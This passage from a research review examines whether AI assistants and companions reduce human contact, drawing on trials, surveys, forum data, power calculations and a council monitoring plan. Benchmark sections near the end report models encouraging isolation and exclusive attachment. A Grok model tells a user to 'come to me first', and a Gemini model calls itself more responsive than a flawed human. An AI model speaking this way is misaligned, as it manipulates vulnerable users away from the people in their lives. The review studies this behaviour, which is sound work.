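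If ChatGPT users behave the same way, blocking AI would barely reduce their screen time, so less screen time could not explain much of the increase in contact. Zhao and colleagues' daily surveys covered mood, socialising and work but not screen time, so they don't show whether this is true. But loneliness fell no further among heavy daily users than among light ones, which is hard to explain if the benefit came from the time freed up. Less screen time probably accounts for some of the effect but not all of it.

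To settle the question, a third group could give up another website they used about as much as ChatGPT. If they also met more people, by as much as the group without AI did, the cause would be the break from a screen rather than the loss of AI help.

### Students who send each other to ChatGPT

Even when students ask a classmate for help, they can be referred to AI or given its answers. Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities in 2024 for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*. Thirteen described help between students that now passed through AI. One said that if you admit you are struggling, someone will probably tell you to "just ChatGPT that instead". Another put her classmates' questions to ChatGPT and passed on the answers, and when they thanked her she felt she had done nothing.

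Students who avoid AI can also lose help from their peers. When one student who had never used it asked friends for a push in the right direction, they gave her code from ChatGPT. Another student said that her classes' Discord group chats, once full of homework questions, had gone quiet. Students who only read those chats have also lost a way to learn from questions they hadn't thought to ask.

Hou and colleagues call these changes anecdotal. The students were also comparing 2024 with a period when the pandemic may have made online chats unusually busy. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) surveyed students at several institutions. University students ranked online search and friends above generative AI as sources of help, and high school students ranked friends first. These rankings can't show whether students ask friends as often as they used to, but they suggest that AI had not become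 the first choice for most of them.

### Question-and-answer forums

Online forums keep a public record of every question, so researchers can count requests for help directly. On Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, new questions fell from 108,563 in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, to 25,566 in December 2024, according to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026). AI accounts for only part of that 76% fall. Published estimates of ChatGPT's effect on the site include declines of 14% and 25%.

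Reddit did not show the same pattern. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give advice on practical matters such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities, where AI has less to offer. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts increased slightly, but too little to hide even the smallest decline that earlier research had reported for Reddit.

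Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated the analysis using 66 dates from before ChatGPT existed. They often found apparent effects as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of communities were already growing or shrinking at different rates. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but those communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year. These results are a good reason to distrust simple before-and-after comparisons, including the one for Stack Overflow. However, the main Reddit comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used AI, so it can't rule out a later decline.

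The kind of question people stop asking each other may matter more than the number. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) finds that easy questions on Stack Overflow declined while difficult ones became more common. If the same happens between neighbours, they will still ask each other about a divorce or a diagnosis but not about finding a plumber. Easy questions are the ones people can ask someone they hardly know, so asking fewer of them might do more to prevent new friendships than to weaken old ones.

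### Asking colleagues

People get to know each other at work partly by asking for help. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1980s study of the American research laboratory Bell Labs, which found that its star performers had built networks of colleagues with whom they exchanged help, but were no cleverer than others.

Chow and colleagues asked 248 American office workers to imagine doing a task with or without AI and then say whether they would seek a particular colleague's feedback. Intentions to seek help were 0.24 points lower with AI on a five-point scale. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41 points), followed by checking a piece of work (0.26). It was small and not statistically significant for looking up information (0.12), perhaps because people were already reluctant to bother colleagues with such questions. This fits poorly with the argument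 about small favours, since AI should replace requests to look things up most easily.

People were also more willing to ask for help when their colleagues could see their conversation with the AI. Some explained that the colleague would already know the background and see that they had tried. But all of these answers were about imagined situations, and Chow and colleagues recruited only people who used AI regularly and did not distrust it.

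Workers who describe their real habits also report asking colleagues less. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) surveyed 48 people who program, mostly software engineers, and they said they talk to peers about technical problems less when they program with AI. Anthropic staff told the company that they now turn to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues, and one found it sad to "need" colleagues less. In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), a junior engineer recalled a mentor who finished by saying that any further questions could go to GPT.

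*What do professional software developers need to know to succeed* (2025) suggests that when AI answers simple questions, colleagues can spend their time together on more meaningful ones. Chow and colleagues also cite research in which people who often used AI at work were lonelier but also felt a greater need for company, which led them to help colleagues more.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), which recorded what workers did rather than asking them, found no loss of contact. The six-month trial covered 7,137 workers at 66 firms and gave a random group of them Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool built into email, meeting and word-processing software. That group spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the control group, but replied to about as many email threads and spent about as much time in meetings.

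This trial is much larger than the others, and it uses records instead of relying on people's memory. But it tested an early tool that mainly helped people get through their messages faster. The records also don't cover in-person conversations, so they wouldn't show the loss if a programmer asked Claude why her code fails instead of asking a colleague at the next desk.

None of these studies counted how often people asked friends or relatives for help. The forum data cover questions to strangers, and the Copilot trial recorded contact between colleagues. Zhao and colleagues measured how often people met, but not who asked whom for what. They also reported time spent socialising in standard deviations rather than hours, so their published results don't give a crowd-out rate either.

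### What personal agents could take over

ChatGPT can tell the woman with the dripping tap which plumber to call, but a personal agent could also book the plumber and pay the bill. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026, after the deactivation experiment had ended. No published trial seems to have tested how such agents affect human contact.

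Suppose a man is organising a dinner for his mother's 70th birthday. He would normally ring the restaurant, text his two sisters about dates and ask a cousin who made last year's cake. An agent could do all of this by email. He probably won't miss the call to the restaurant, though for someone who lives alone, a few words with a shopkeeper may be the only conversation of the day. The texts matter more, because one of his sisters might have mentioned in reply that her son was in hospital. If the sisters have agents too, all three could agree on a date without contacting each other.

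An agent could also bring people together. Old friends often go a year without meeting because nobody gets round to suggesting a date. If an agent finds a date for them, they miss out on exchanging a dozen messages about scheduling, but most people would prefer an evening together to those messages.

Agents will also make lost contact harder to detect. The Copilot trial counted the email threads that workers replied to, which made sense when a person had to at least approve each reply. If a man's agent answers his sister's email by itself, the same method would count the two as in touch even if he never read it.

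## Who loses contact, and what happens over months

Trials of AI mostly report averages, which can hide opposite changes in different people. Suppose 100 people start using an AI companion. Eighty have plenty of friends, use it to rehearse awkward conversations, and each gain 10 minutes of human contact a week. The other twenty see hardly anyone, and each lose 40 minutes. The gains and losses both total 800 minutes, so the average change is zero, even though a fifth of the group has lost much of the little human contact they had.

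Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue in "How AI companions could deepen social inequality" (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026) that AI companions may divide people in roughly this way. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), they expect people with strong families and friendships to use AI alongside those relationships, and lonely people to use it instead of human company. Lonely people would then get less practice at dealing with others, and their social skills would decline. Zhang Qiyang says that whether the technology is beneficial or harmful is "the wrong question", because the answer depends on who is using it.

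The paper organises existing evidence into a framework and reports no new trial. It calls the pattern "rich-get-richer", a phrase Robert Kraut's team used in 2002 for the different outcomes of extraverts and introverts who went online. The team found the same split between people with more and less social support. According to SmarterArticles, AI companions could widen the gap further, because a lonely person in a 1990s chat room was at least talking to other people.

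The more hopeful social compensation hypothesis predicts that people with few human contacts will look for company elsewhere and benefit from finding it, much as defenders of AI companions claim. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research in which isolated people find AI companions very useful for relieving passing loneliness, and other research in which heavy use displaces human contact most among people with little support. The same person may experience both effects, feeling better in the short term but having fewer friends a year later.

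Only a large trial can show whether isolated people fare worse. Researchers have to compare AI's effect in one half of the sample with its effect in the other, and the margin of error on that difference is twice the margin on the overall average. The French trial of daily AI conversations had enough people to detect an average effect of 0.06 SD, so it could reliably detect a gap between isolated and well-connected people only if the gap was about 0.12 SD or more. The trials with 200 or 300 participants would detect only a very large gap.

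### Lonely users and lost contact

Surveys often find that AI companion users are lonelier than other people. This may be because people who were already lonely took up AI. The finding doesn't show that AI made them lonelier, or that an hour of AI use harms lonely people more than others.

SmarterArticles describes a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who had used the companion app Replika for at least a month. Ninety per cent reported loneliness, and 30 students said without being asked that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. SmarterArticles takes this as evidence of substitution because the chatbot gave these students support that no human in their lives was giving. But if nobody was giving that support, the chatbot did not replace anyone. To show substitution, the study would need to find that students had stopped confiding in people they used to confide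 in.

Isolated people also have fewer hours to lose. A man whose only regular contact is a weekly 20-minute phone call with his sister can lose at most 20 minutes a week. A woman who sees friends four evenings a week could lose one evening and still have plenty of company. Well-connected people might therefore lose the most hours while isolated people are harmed most, and a comparison of crowd-out rates would make the man's loss look less serious than the woman's.

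### Character.AI users with few close contacts

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested part of the unequal-effects view in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI about the size of their close social networks and their well-being, measured by a score that combined life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. Of these adults, 237 also donated their chats, more than 460,000 messages in total.

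People with smaller networks were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots. In the whole sample, 11.8% gave that answer, and people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller were about 3 percentage points more likely to give it. The link was weaker when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions of their chatbots, and it disappeared when they used the donated chats. Single people were slightly less likely than people with partners to name companionship, the opposite of what the compensation hypothesis would suggest. Companion users therefore tended to have somewhat smaller networks, but the difference is far too small to assume that a typical companion user has no friends.

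People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship had well-being about half a standard deviation lower than other users (β = −0.48). The gap was wider among those who used the chatbots intensively or told them more about themselves. The difference is sizeable, but Zhang and colleagues measured everything once and had no comparison group of people who didn't use Character.AI. A man going through a divorce, for example, may be unhappy, want company from a chatbot and have a lot to tell it, all because of the divorce.

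If the unequal-effects view is right, companionship use should also go with especially low well-being among people with small social networks. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of this. Their 2025 abstract listed a lack of strong human support as one factor that made the link between companionship use and low well-being worse, but they dropped the claim from the later abstract. Only about 130 participants named companionship as their main use, so the study could have missed a real difference.

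Press coverage went further than the paper. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), links intense use among people with small networks to poor well-being. It also warns of a vicious circle in which isolated people turn to AI, see even fewer people and become lonelier. This is plausible, but a survey that questioned people only once can't show whether it happens.

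### The same users a year later

In *Living with AI Companions*, largely the same team surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Both studies' samples are Character.AI users recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The samples may therefore overlap, so the two studies shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

In the second survey, the researchers asked people how much time they had spent with others in person on an average day in the past week. Those more involved with chatbots reported less time. The coefficient was −0.17 for intensity of use, −0.14 for companionship and −0.15 for telling chatbots personal things. At −0.15, someone one standard deviation above average in chatbot involvement would typically rank around the 44th percentile for time with people, instead of the 50th. People who spent less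 time with others also had lower well-being.

The paper's subtitle, *Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction*, suggests that AI use reduces human contact, which in turn reduces well-being. But the researchers asked about in-person time only at the second survey and compared it with chatbot use at that same survey, so they can't tell whether anyone's in-person time had fallen. Some participants may have turned to the chatbot because they already had little company.

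Something else could also have changed both in-person time and Character.AI use. The question about in-person time included classmates and coworkers, so a person who lost an office job between the two surveys would have less contact and more free time for Character.AI. The analysis adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the platform, but not for changes in work or health.

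Use at the first survey is a better test of cause because it came before the later outcomes. It had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and later use. They did find a small indirect link. Heavy early users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey had lower well-being. This last link is again between use and well-being measured at the same time.

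The two Character.AI studies also differ on heavy use. More intensive use went with higher well-being in the single survey but with lower well-being in the follow-up. This may be because the first analysis considered intensity and companionship together, while the follow-up analysed them separately, so the follow-up's figure for intensity may partly reflect companionship. The intensity scale also covers whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots and whether they would be sorry to lose them, so it isn't a simple count of hours. The coefficients therefore can't provide a crowd-out rate.

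Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left Prolific. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but at least part of the drop reflects who answered, because people with lower well-being at the start were more likely to come back. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but this can't fully account for differences they didn't measure.

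### Which comes first

Folk and Dunn's year-long study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, is better suited to examining whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or the reverse, because it tested both. Chatbot use predicted later loneliness only on a single question about emotional isolation. On the broader measure of social connection, it didn't predict feeling less connected later, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

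Together the two findings would make a vicious circle, but each relies on a different measure. A single question may detect changes in feeling that a broad scale misses, or it may be more prone to chance results. Feelings of connection may also change too slowly to show up within a year. Neither measure counts how often people met, so someone could become more emotionally isolated while seeing friends as often as before.

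People may also start using a companion when their lives are already getting worse. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* included a quasi-experiment, which estimates an effect without random assignment, using social media posts. It found that users of AI companions wrote more about grief and relationships, and also more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. A bereavement could explain much of that, because it could lead someone both to write about grief and to want company. Researchers can match users to people with similar earlier posts, but those posts may not mention that a parent is dying.

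For adults who already have little company, there is reasonable evidence that disconnection leads to more chatbot use, and weaker evidence that chatbot use then makes them lonelier. The long studies haven't shown that this use reduces their contact with other people.

### How a month with AI changes whom people want to talk to

Even if isolated people mostly turn to AI because they are isolated, using it may change what they do next. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder.

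Their main evidence comes from the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues. At the beginning and end, participants said which they would rather confide in, a person or an AI. Shi and colleagues report how the answers changed according to the topics that the trial had assigned:

| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Anything the participant chose | −5.4% | +9.5% |
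| Impersonal | Little change | Little change |

Shi and colleagues don't say whether these are percentage points or changes relative to the starting level. If 70% of a group preferred a human at the start, a fall of 10.3 percentage points would leave about 60%, while a relative fall of 10.3% would leave about 63%. In both cases, most of the group would still prefer a human.

Talking to ChatGPT about personal matters seems to have made people more willing to do it again. The trial assigned topics at random, so existing differences between the groups are unlikely to explain this. Familiarity with ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation either, because people assigned impersonal topics used the same system for the same four weeks.

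The figures measure stated preferences, though, not whom people called. A man who had never considered telling a chatbot about his marriage might try it, find it helpful and say at the end of the month that he would do it again, while still telling his brother everything he used to. The later analysis of the trial found no significant effects of the assigned topic, so there is no sign that the groups whose preferences changed most became lonelier than the others. Preferences may change within weeks and behaviour may follow over months, but the trial was too short to show that.

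Path dependence also implies that the change lasts. Shi and colleagues collected answers only at the start and end of the 28 days, so they can't show whether people returned to their old preferences once the daily conversations stopped. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people became less lonely after two weeks without AI, which suggests that established users can still change.

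*Living with AI Companions* provides some evidence of how habits change over a year. People who used chatbots more intensively at the first survey were later more likely to use them for company and to tell them personal things, even after accounting for how much they had done so before. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This fits Shi and colleagues' argument that people can drift into emotional use without seeking it.

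But 108 of the 439 people who returned, about a quarter, had stopped using the chatbots. People who had at first used them mainly for companionship were no more likely than others to continue. Many people evidently can leave an AI companion, though the study doesn't show whether those who stopped went back to friends, moved to another app or lost interest.

### Teenagers

Losing practice at friendships could matter more for a 13-year-old, who is still learning to handle them, than for adults who use chatbots, most of whom learned without one. Disabled World's *AI Companions May Stunt How Teens Learn Relationships* (2026) reproduces an Arizona State University account of a commentary in The Lancet Child and Adolescent Health. The commentary raises the concern that asking chatbots about friendships, family conflict and romance could change how young people learn to manage relationships. It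 draws on surveys and a youth advisory board of high school students, not on a trial.

*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites surveys in which about two thirds of American teenagers used AI chatbots and around three in ten did so daily. In Britain, 64% of children aged 9 to 17 had used one, most often for schoolwork and information, though some also used them for conversation and advice. These figures indicate how many young people could be affected, but they don't measure how many see less of their friends.

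*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots. The posts described chatbots providing comfort and practice for relationships, but also replacing people and disrupting school and social life. Users felt guilt, obligation or grief towards the chatbot even when they knew it was artificial. These feelings could make it harder to leave, even for someone who wants to spend more time with friends. The posts can't show how common any of this is, because people with a problem have more reason to post than people who used a chatbot for a week and forgot about it.

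Selection probably matters for teenagers too. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that chatbots with a relational style appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. A survey could therefore find that teenagers who use chatbots heavily are lonelier, even if the chatbots had no effect. Trials could separate selection from the chatbots' effects, but the main ones recruited adults. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* notes that the Fang trial excluded everyone under 18.

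School also makes lost contact harder to see. A girl who starts telling a chatbot, instead of her best friend, about arguments with her parents will still sit next to that friend in class every day. Her friend would notice that she no longer talks about home, but her hours with other people may hardly change. Teenagers could start confiding less in other people well before they spend less time with them, and most published surveys would record neither change.

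### Older people and people with disabilities

The Character.AI studies provide very little evidence about old age. In the follow-up sample of *Living with AI Companions*, the median age was 26 and the oldest person was 66. It would be a mistake to apply its results to an 85-year-old who got a companion robot from her local authority.

Selection also works differently for older people. A young adult usually chooses a chatbot, while an older person often receives a device because a relative or an agency thinks they are lonely. For example, a daughter might buy her father a companion device the month after her mother dies, when he has just lost his main source of company. A survey of such users would show that they had recently lost a great deal of contact, but that loss came before the device. The device could only have crowded out contact that they lost afterwards.

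Older people may also want something different from AI. Asian Scientist Magazine's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports that they prefer companions that are open about being machines. Someone who thinks of the device as a machine might be less inclined to let it replace a friend, though the ChatGPT users in the Fang trial also knew they were talking to an AI, and those with personal topics still became more willing to confide in it.

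When a disabled person's health worsens, the resulting loss of social contact can easily be mistaken for an effect of AI. For example, a woman with multiple sclerosis who has a relapse might miss her weekly pottery class, spend more time at home and talk to a chatbot most afternoons. The relapse would have caused both her increased chatbot use and her reduced contact. The Character.AI studies adjusted for age, gender and relationship status but not for disability, so a case like hers could look like displacement in their results.

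AI could still reduce her contact with other people later. If she recovers enough to return to the class but has got used to spending her afternoons with the chatbot, she may not go back. She would have started using it because of the relapse, but it would be the reason she still sees fewer people six months later. Monthly surveys of her health, chatbot use and outings could separate the effect of the relapse from that of the chatbot, while two surveys a year apart probably would not. Someone who can't leave home at all depends on visitors and on whoever pays for her care, so the risk to her lies more in other people's decisions.

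## Measures that would detect lost human contact

A company that runs a chatbot can measure how long people use it, whether they liked a conversation and whether their mood improved. All three can rise while users see less of other people. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports Anthropic's finding that people who talk to Claude about emotional issues tend to grow more positive during the conversation. That finding doesn't show whether they contacted other people afterwards. In the French trial, people rated their AI conversations as pleasant while becoming lonelier.

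Time in the app is just as ambiguous, since the hours may come from friends or from television.

### What to count instead

Measures of contact, support and care each detect some losses and miss others:

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lunches and dinners eaten alone in the past week | Lost company inside and outside the home | Phone calls and visits between meals |
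| Meetings with people from outside the household | Fewer visits and outings | Shorter visits, and less time with a partner |
| Time-use diary | Hours with other people, and what replaced them | Whether anyone asked for help or confided |
| Number of people one can rely on | A shrinking circle | Seeing the same friends less often |
| UCLA loneliness scale | Feeling short of company | Lost contact that AI makes easier to bear |
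| Preferred source of support | Confiding less in people, even if meetings continue | Changes in time spent together |
| Logged care visits | Cuts by a council or care agency | Anything relatives or neighbours do |
| Family hours by task | Relatives dropping company but keeping chores, or the reverse | Help from anyone the researchers don't ask about |
| Staff minutes per resident | Less care per person in a home that keeps its headcount | Whether staff talk to residents |

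A survey question can miss a loss of contact because of how it is worded. Fréget and colleagues let people report up to seven meetings in the past week, so someone who used to meet friends twice a day could lose half of those meetings and still answer seven. They also planned to record whether people had someone to rely on, but not how many, so a man whose confidants fell from four to one would give the same answer both times. Zhao and colleagues used a short version of the Lubben Social Network Scale, which would detect his loss because people count the relatives and friends they hear from, can confide in and could call on for help.

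Diaries give the fullest picture but take the most effort, so researchers often ask for only a day or two. A one-day diary has a six in seven chance of missing a daughter's Sunday visit. The average for a large group will still be right if researchers spread the diary days evenly over the week, but they can't tell which individuals have lost their visitors.

Asking people who they told about the last thing that worried them is a better measure of support than asking who they would prefer to tell, because the answer describes something they did.

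### How many people a trial needs

Even a good measure will miss a loss if the trial is too small. With N people in two equal groups, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error of 2/√N SD, which is roughly how far chance alone tends to move it. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. To meet both standards, the true effect must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so

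smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × 2/√N = 5.6/√N SD

To put this in hours, suppose that weekly time with friends and family has an SD of 10 hours:

| Trial | People | Smallest detectable effect | In weekly time with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika against word games | 183 | 0.41 SD | About 4 hours |
| Two weeks without AI assistants | 625 | 0.22 SD | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| French trial, as planned after dropout | 8,000 | 0.06 SD | About 40 minutes |

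Halving the smallest effect a trial can detect takes four times as many people. Low take-up also increases the number needed. If only 60% of the treatment group use a device, and it affects nobody else, the trial needs about 2.8 times as many people (1/0.6²) to detect the same effect on users.

Measuring people before a trial as well as after it lets researchers detect smaller effects, because they can adjust for differences that existed from the start. If starting and final scores have a correlation of r, the smallest detectable effect is multiplied by √(1 − r²). In the trial by Fang and colleagues, starting scores predicted final ones with coefficients of 0.88 for loneliness and 0.87 for socialising. If these coefficients are treated as correlations, they would cut the smallest detectable effect in a trial of 625 people by about half, from 0.22 to 0.11 SD.

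The gain can be much smaller for counts of recent meetings, so a trial large enough to detect a change in loneliness may be too small to detect a change of the same size in contact. Judging from the p-values that Zhao and colleagues published, their trial could reliably detect a change of about 0.13 SD in loneliness, but only about 0.22 SD in the frequency of in-person interactions. They measured loneliness in more survey waves, and the number of people someone meets probably varies more from week to week than loneliness does, because of holidays, colds and birthdays.

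Precision matters most when a trial finds no effect. If 625 people took part and the two groups had exactly equal results, the 95% confidence interval without repeated measures would still extend 0.16 SD on either side of zero. With an SD of 10 hours, the trial could not rule out a loss of about an hour and a half a week, enough time for a regular lunch with a friend. Researchers could decide in advance what loss would worry them, and conclude that AI is harmless only if the confidence interval rules out a loss that large.

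### Experiments a company or care service could run

A care service that can't install all its devices at once can choose at random who gets one first. The people still waiting then form a comparison group, and everyone eventually gets a device. Randomising individuals is better than randomising whole buildings, because neighbours tend to have similar social lives. Suppose 2,000 people live in 40 buildings of 50, and 5% of the variation in contact lies between buildings. Randomising by building would multiply the variance by 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 2,000 people would provide only as much information as about 580 randomised individually.

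Technology companies already run A/B tests, in which they give different versions of a product to random groups of users and compare the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes using such tests to look for unhealthy replies from a new model. OpenAI could add a question about how many friends or relatives users met last week. With 20,000 answers, it could detect a difference of 0.04 standard deviations between the versions, provided that the version users received did not affect who answered. But an A/B test of features, like the trial by Fang and colleagues, can't show whether using AI at all reduces contact.

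Randomly offering people access to an AI assistant can detect lost human contact. A company could give a free subscription to a random half of the people on a mailing list and survey everyone a few months later. But many people will ignore the offer, and some who weren't offered a subscription will get one anyway. If the offer raises use from 20% to 50%, only three people in ten use the assistant because of it, and the trial needs about 11 times as many people as one in which everyone offered a subscription used it and nobody else did.

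In periodic deactivation, a company would pay a random group of existing users to stop using its chatbot for a few weeks each year. This would show whether the effect grows the longer people have had the habit. The payments to participants that Zhao and colleagues describe add up to at most about $40,000, which any large AI company could easily afford. Participation has to be voluntary, and it would be wrong to include someone who relies on a chatbot in a crisis.

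### What AI companies measure and publish

OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures on emotional reliance. It looks for signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened attachment, or 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. OpenAI detects these signs in what users write, so it would miss someone who has stopped seeing friends but never mentions it.

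OpenAI also tests its models' replies to difficult conversations using an automated grader. Across more than 1,000 of these conversations, an updated GPT-5 was rated as following the company's policy on emotional reliance 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. The policy involves hard judgements, and clinicians who rated replies to sensitive conversations of this kind agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

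OpenAI has since made emotional reliance a standard part of its safety testing. In November 2025 it reported that GPT-5.1 did slightly worse on this test than the model it replaced, but released GPT-5.1 while it investigated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance for users under 18. The company trains the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real-world relationships.

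Anthropic has rated Claude conversations for attachment and for reliance and dependency, on scales from none to severe. The Decoder reports that Anthropic found attachment in about 1 in 1,200 interactions and reliance and dependency in about 1 in 2,500. These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's, because the two companies use different definitions and OpenAI counts users and messages rather than interactions. The well-being tests that Anthropic describes in a separate post focus on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

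In August 2026 Anthropic offered $5 million for independent tests of how AI affects users' well-being. It acknowledged that the industry still lacks clear standards for what a model should do when a user begins to seek companionship from it. Its guidance for applicants, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, recommends comparing automated grades with expert ones and simulated users with real usage, but does not ask applicants to find out whether users see other people less.

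### Tests of whether models encourage human ties

Outside researchers have built several tests of how models respond to people who are growing attached to them. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) sent 368 messages to four models and found that replies reinforcing companionship were much more common than replies setting boundaries. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reuses the test with three AI judges instead of one, and its main analysis includes a measure of whether a reply encourages isolation.

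*INTIMA* covers single replies, but people usually get attached over many exchanges. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) had an AI play four users, including a recently widowed retiree, who grew more attached over up to 12 exchanges. AI judges then scored the replies on seven behaviours, such as agreeing to substitute for people. One Grok model told a user to "come to me first" because it was always available. Grok models scored worst overall and Claude models best.

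One of the two judges was itself a Claude model, but the other, from OpenAI, ranked the models in almost the same order. They agreed much less on whether pressure from the user made a model worse, reaching opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 comparisons. Their scores for individual replies correlated at only 0.49 on accepting the role of a substitute for people, which is the behaviour closest to crowding out.

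*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reached a different result for Grok. It tested 26 models on opening messages, checking among other things whether they encouraged attachment or prolonged use, and found that Grok models had gone from the highest violation rate to the lowest in 19 months. The two tests may have used different versions of Grok, or a model may respond well to an opening message but less well later in the conversation. A care service would need to test the version it plans to buy, in conversations as long as its clients are likely to have.

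*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models in conversations of up to six exchanges. The models encouraged social isolation in 76.7% of conversations and invited the user to come back or carry on in 98.3%. Each figure is based on only about 60 conversations. The simulated users were instructed to keep pushing, so models probably behave better in ordinary use. When one simulated user felt unheard by her sister, Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but under pressure it called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

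Nobody seems to have checked any of these company metrics or model tests against how often users meet other people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compared their AI judge with outside experts, who agreed with it in 83.3% of cases, but the experts were rating transcripts. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) classifies what users themselves write, with separate categories for redirecting feelings towards the AI and for losing contact with others. This is closer to measuring lost contact, but it still relies on users' accounts rather than a count of how often they meet people.

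A direct check would randomly assign people to a model that scores well on these tests or one that scores badly, then count how often they meet other people over several months. If both groups met people equally often, the score would be a poor guide to lost contact. The tests also cover only emotional conversations, so they would miss the contact lost when someone asks a model a practical question, such as how long to soak chickpeas, instead of calling his mother.

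### A monitoring plan for 2,000 older people

Suppose a council plans to give AI companions to 2,000 people over 75 who live alone. It draws lots to decide which 1,000 get one now and which 1,000 get one a year later. At the start and every three months, an interviewer rings everyone and asks how many times they met a relative, friend or neighbour in person in the past week. The interviewer also asks about phone calls with people they know, meals eaten alone and loneliness. Five ten-minute calls to each person take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for one interviewer. The calls are human contact too, but both groups get the same number.

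The council chooses in-person meetings as its main outcome before it starts. Assume that people average four a week with an SD of three, that starting and final counts have a correlation of 0.6, and that a fifth of people die, move away or stop answering. With 1,600 people left, the standard error is

2/√1,600 × √(1 − 0.6²) × 3 = 0.12 meetings a week

The council decides that losing half a meeting a week would be unacceptable, and sets its threshold at half that loss. After a year, it compares the people who have companions with the second thousand, who are still waiting, adjusting for how many meetings each group had at the start. If the people with companions average at least 0.25 fewer meetings a week, the second thousand don't get their devices until the council has changed the product or how it uses the product.

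| True effect of the companions | Chance of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| No lost meetings | 2% |
| 0.25 fewer meetings a week | 50% |
| 0.5 fewer meetings a week | 98% |

Requiring a statistically significant loss would give almost the same threshold here, but it would miss large losses in a smaller service. The council should redo the calculation with its own starting data before it sees any results. It can also check after six months, using a stricter threshold of 0.5 meetings to add almost no false alarms. The comparison includes everyone who was due to get a companion, even those who don't use it, because relatives may respond to an unused device too.

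The council also has to monitor whether it is cutting paid care itself. If care workers log when they arrive and leave, the council can compare the minutes of paid care in the two groups. If those minutes have an SD of 250 a week and a correlation of 0.9 with their starting level, the council could use logs for 2,000 people to detect a difference of about 14 minutes a week, or one short call. If the companion group loses 15 minutes or more a week relative to the other group, a manager reviews every care plan that staff have cut since the devices arrived. The council also asks one relative of each person, where there is one, how many hours a week the relative spends helping with chores and personal care and keeping the person company.

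A group's average contact can barely change when one woman loses her only visitor. If anyone in either group who used to have visitors reports none at two calls in a row, a member of staff goes to see them. Some alarms will be false, for example when a son was abroad both times, but a false alarm leads only to an unneeded visit.

The threshold for meetings applies even if loneliness falls. The council would then have to ask the people who lost visits whether they had wanted fewer, and ask their relatives why they stopped visiting.

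## Product and care-service choices that could limit the loss

A council that finds its AI companions are costing people visits has to decide what to change. No trial has yet shown that any particular feature or rule preserves visits, phone calls or shared meals. But researchers have tested some of the options against related outcomes, such as loneliness and attachment to the AI:

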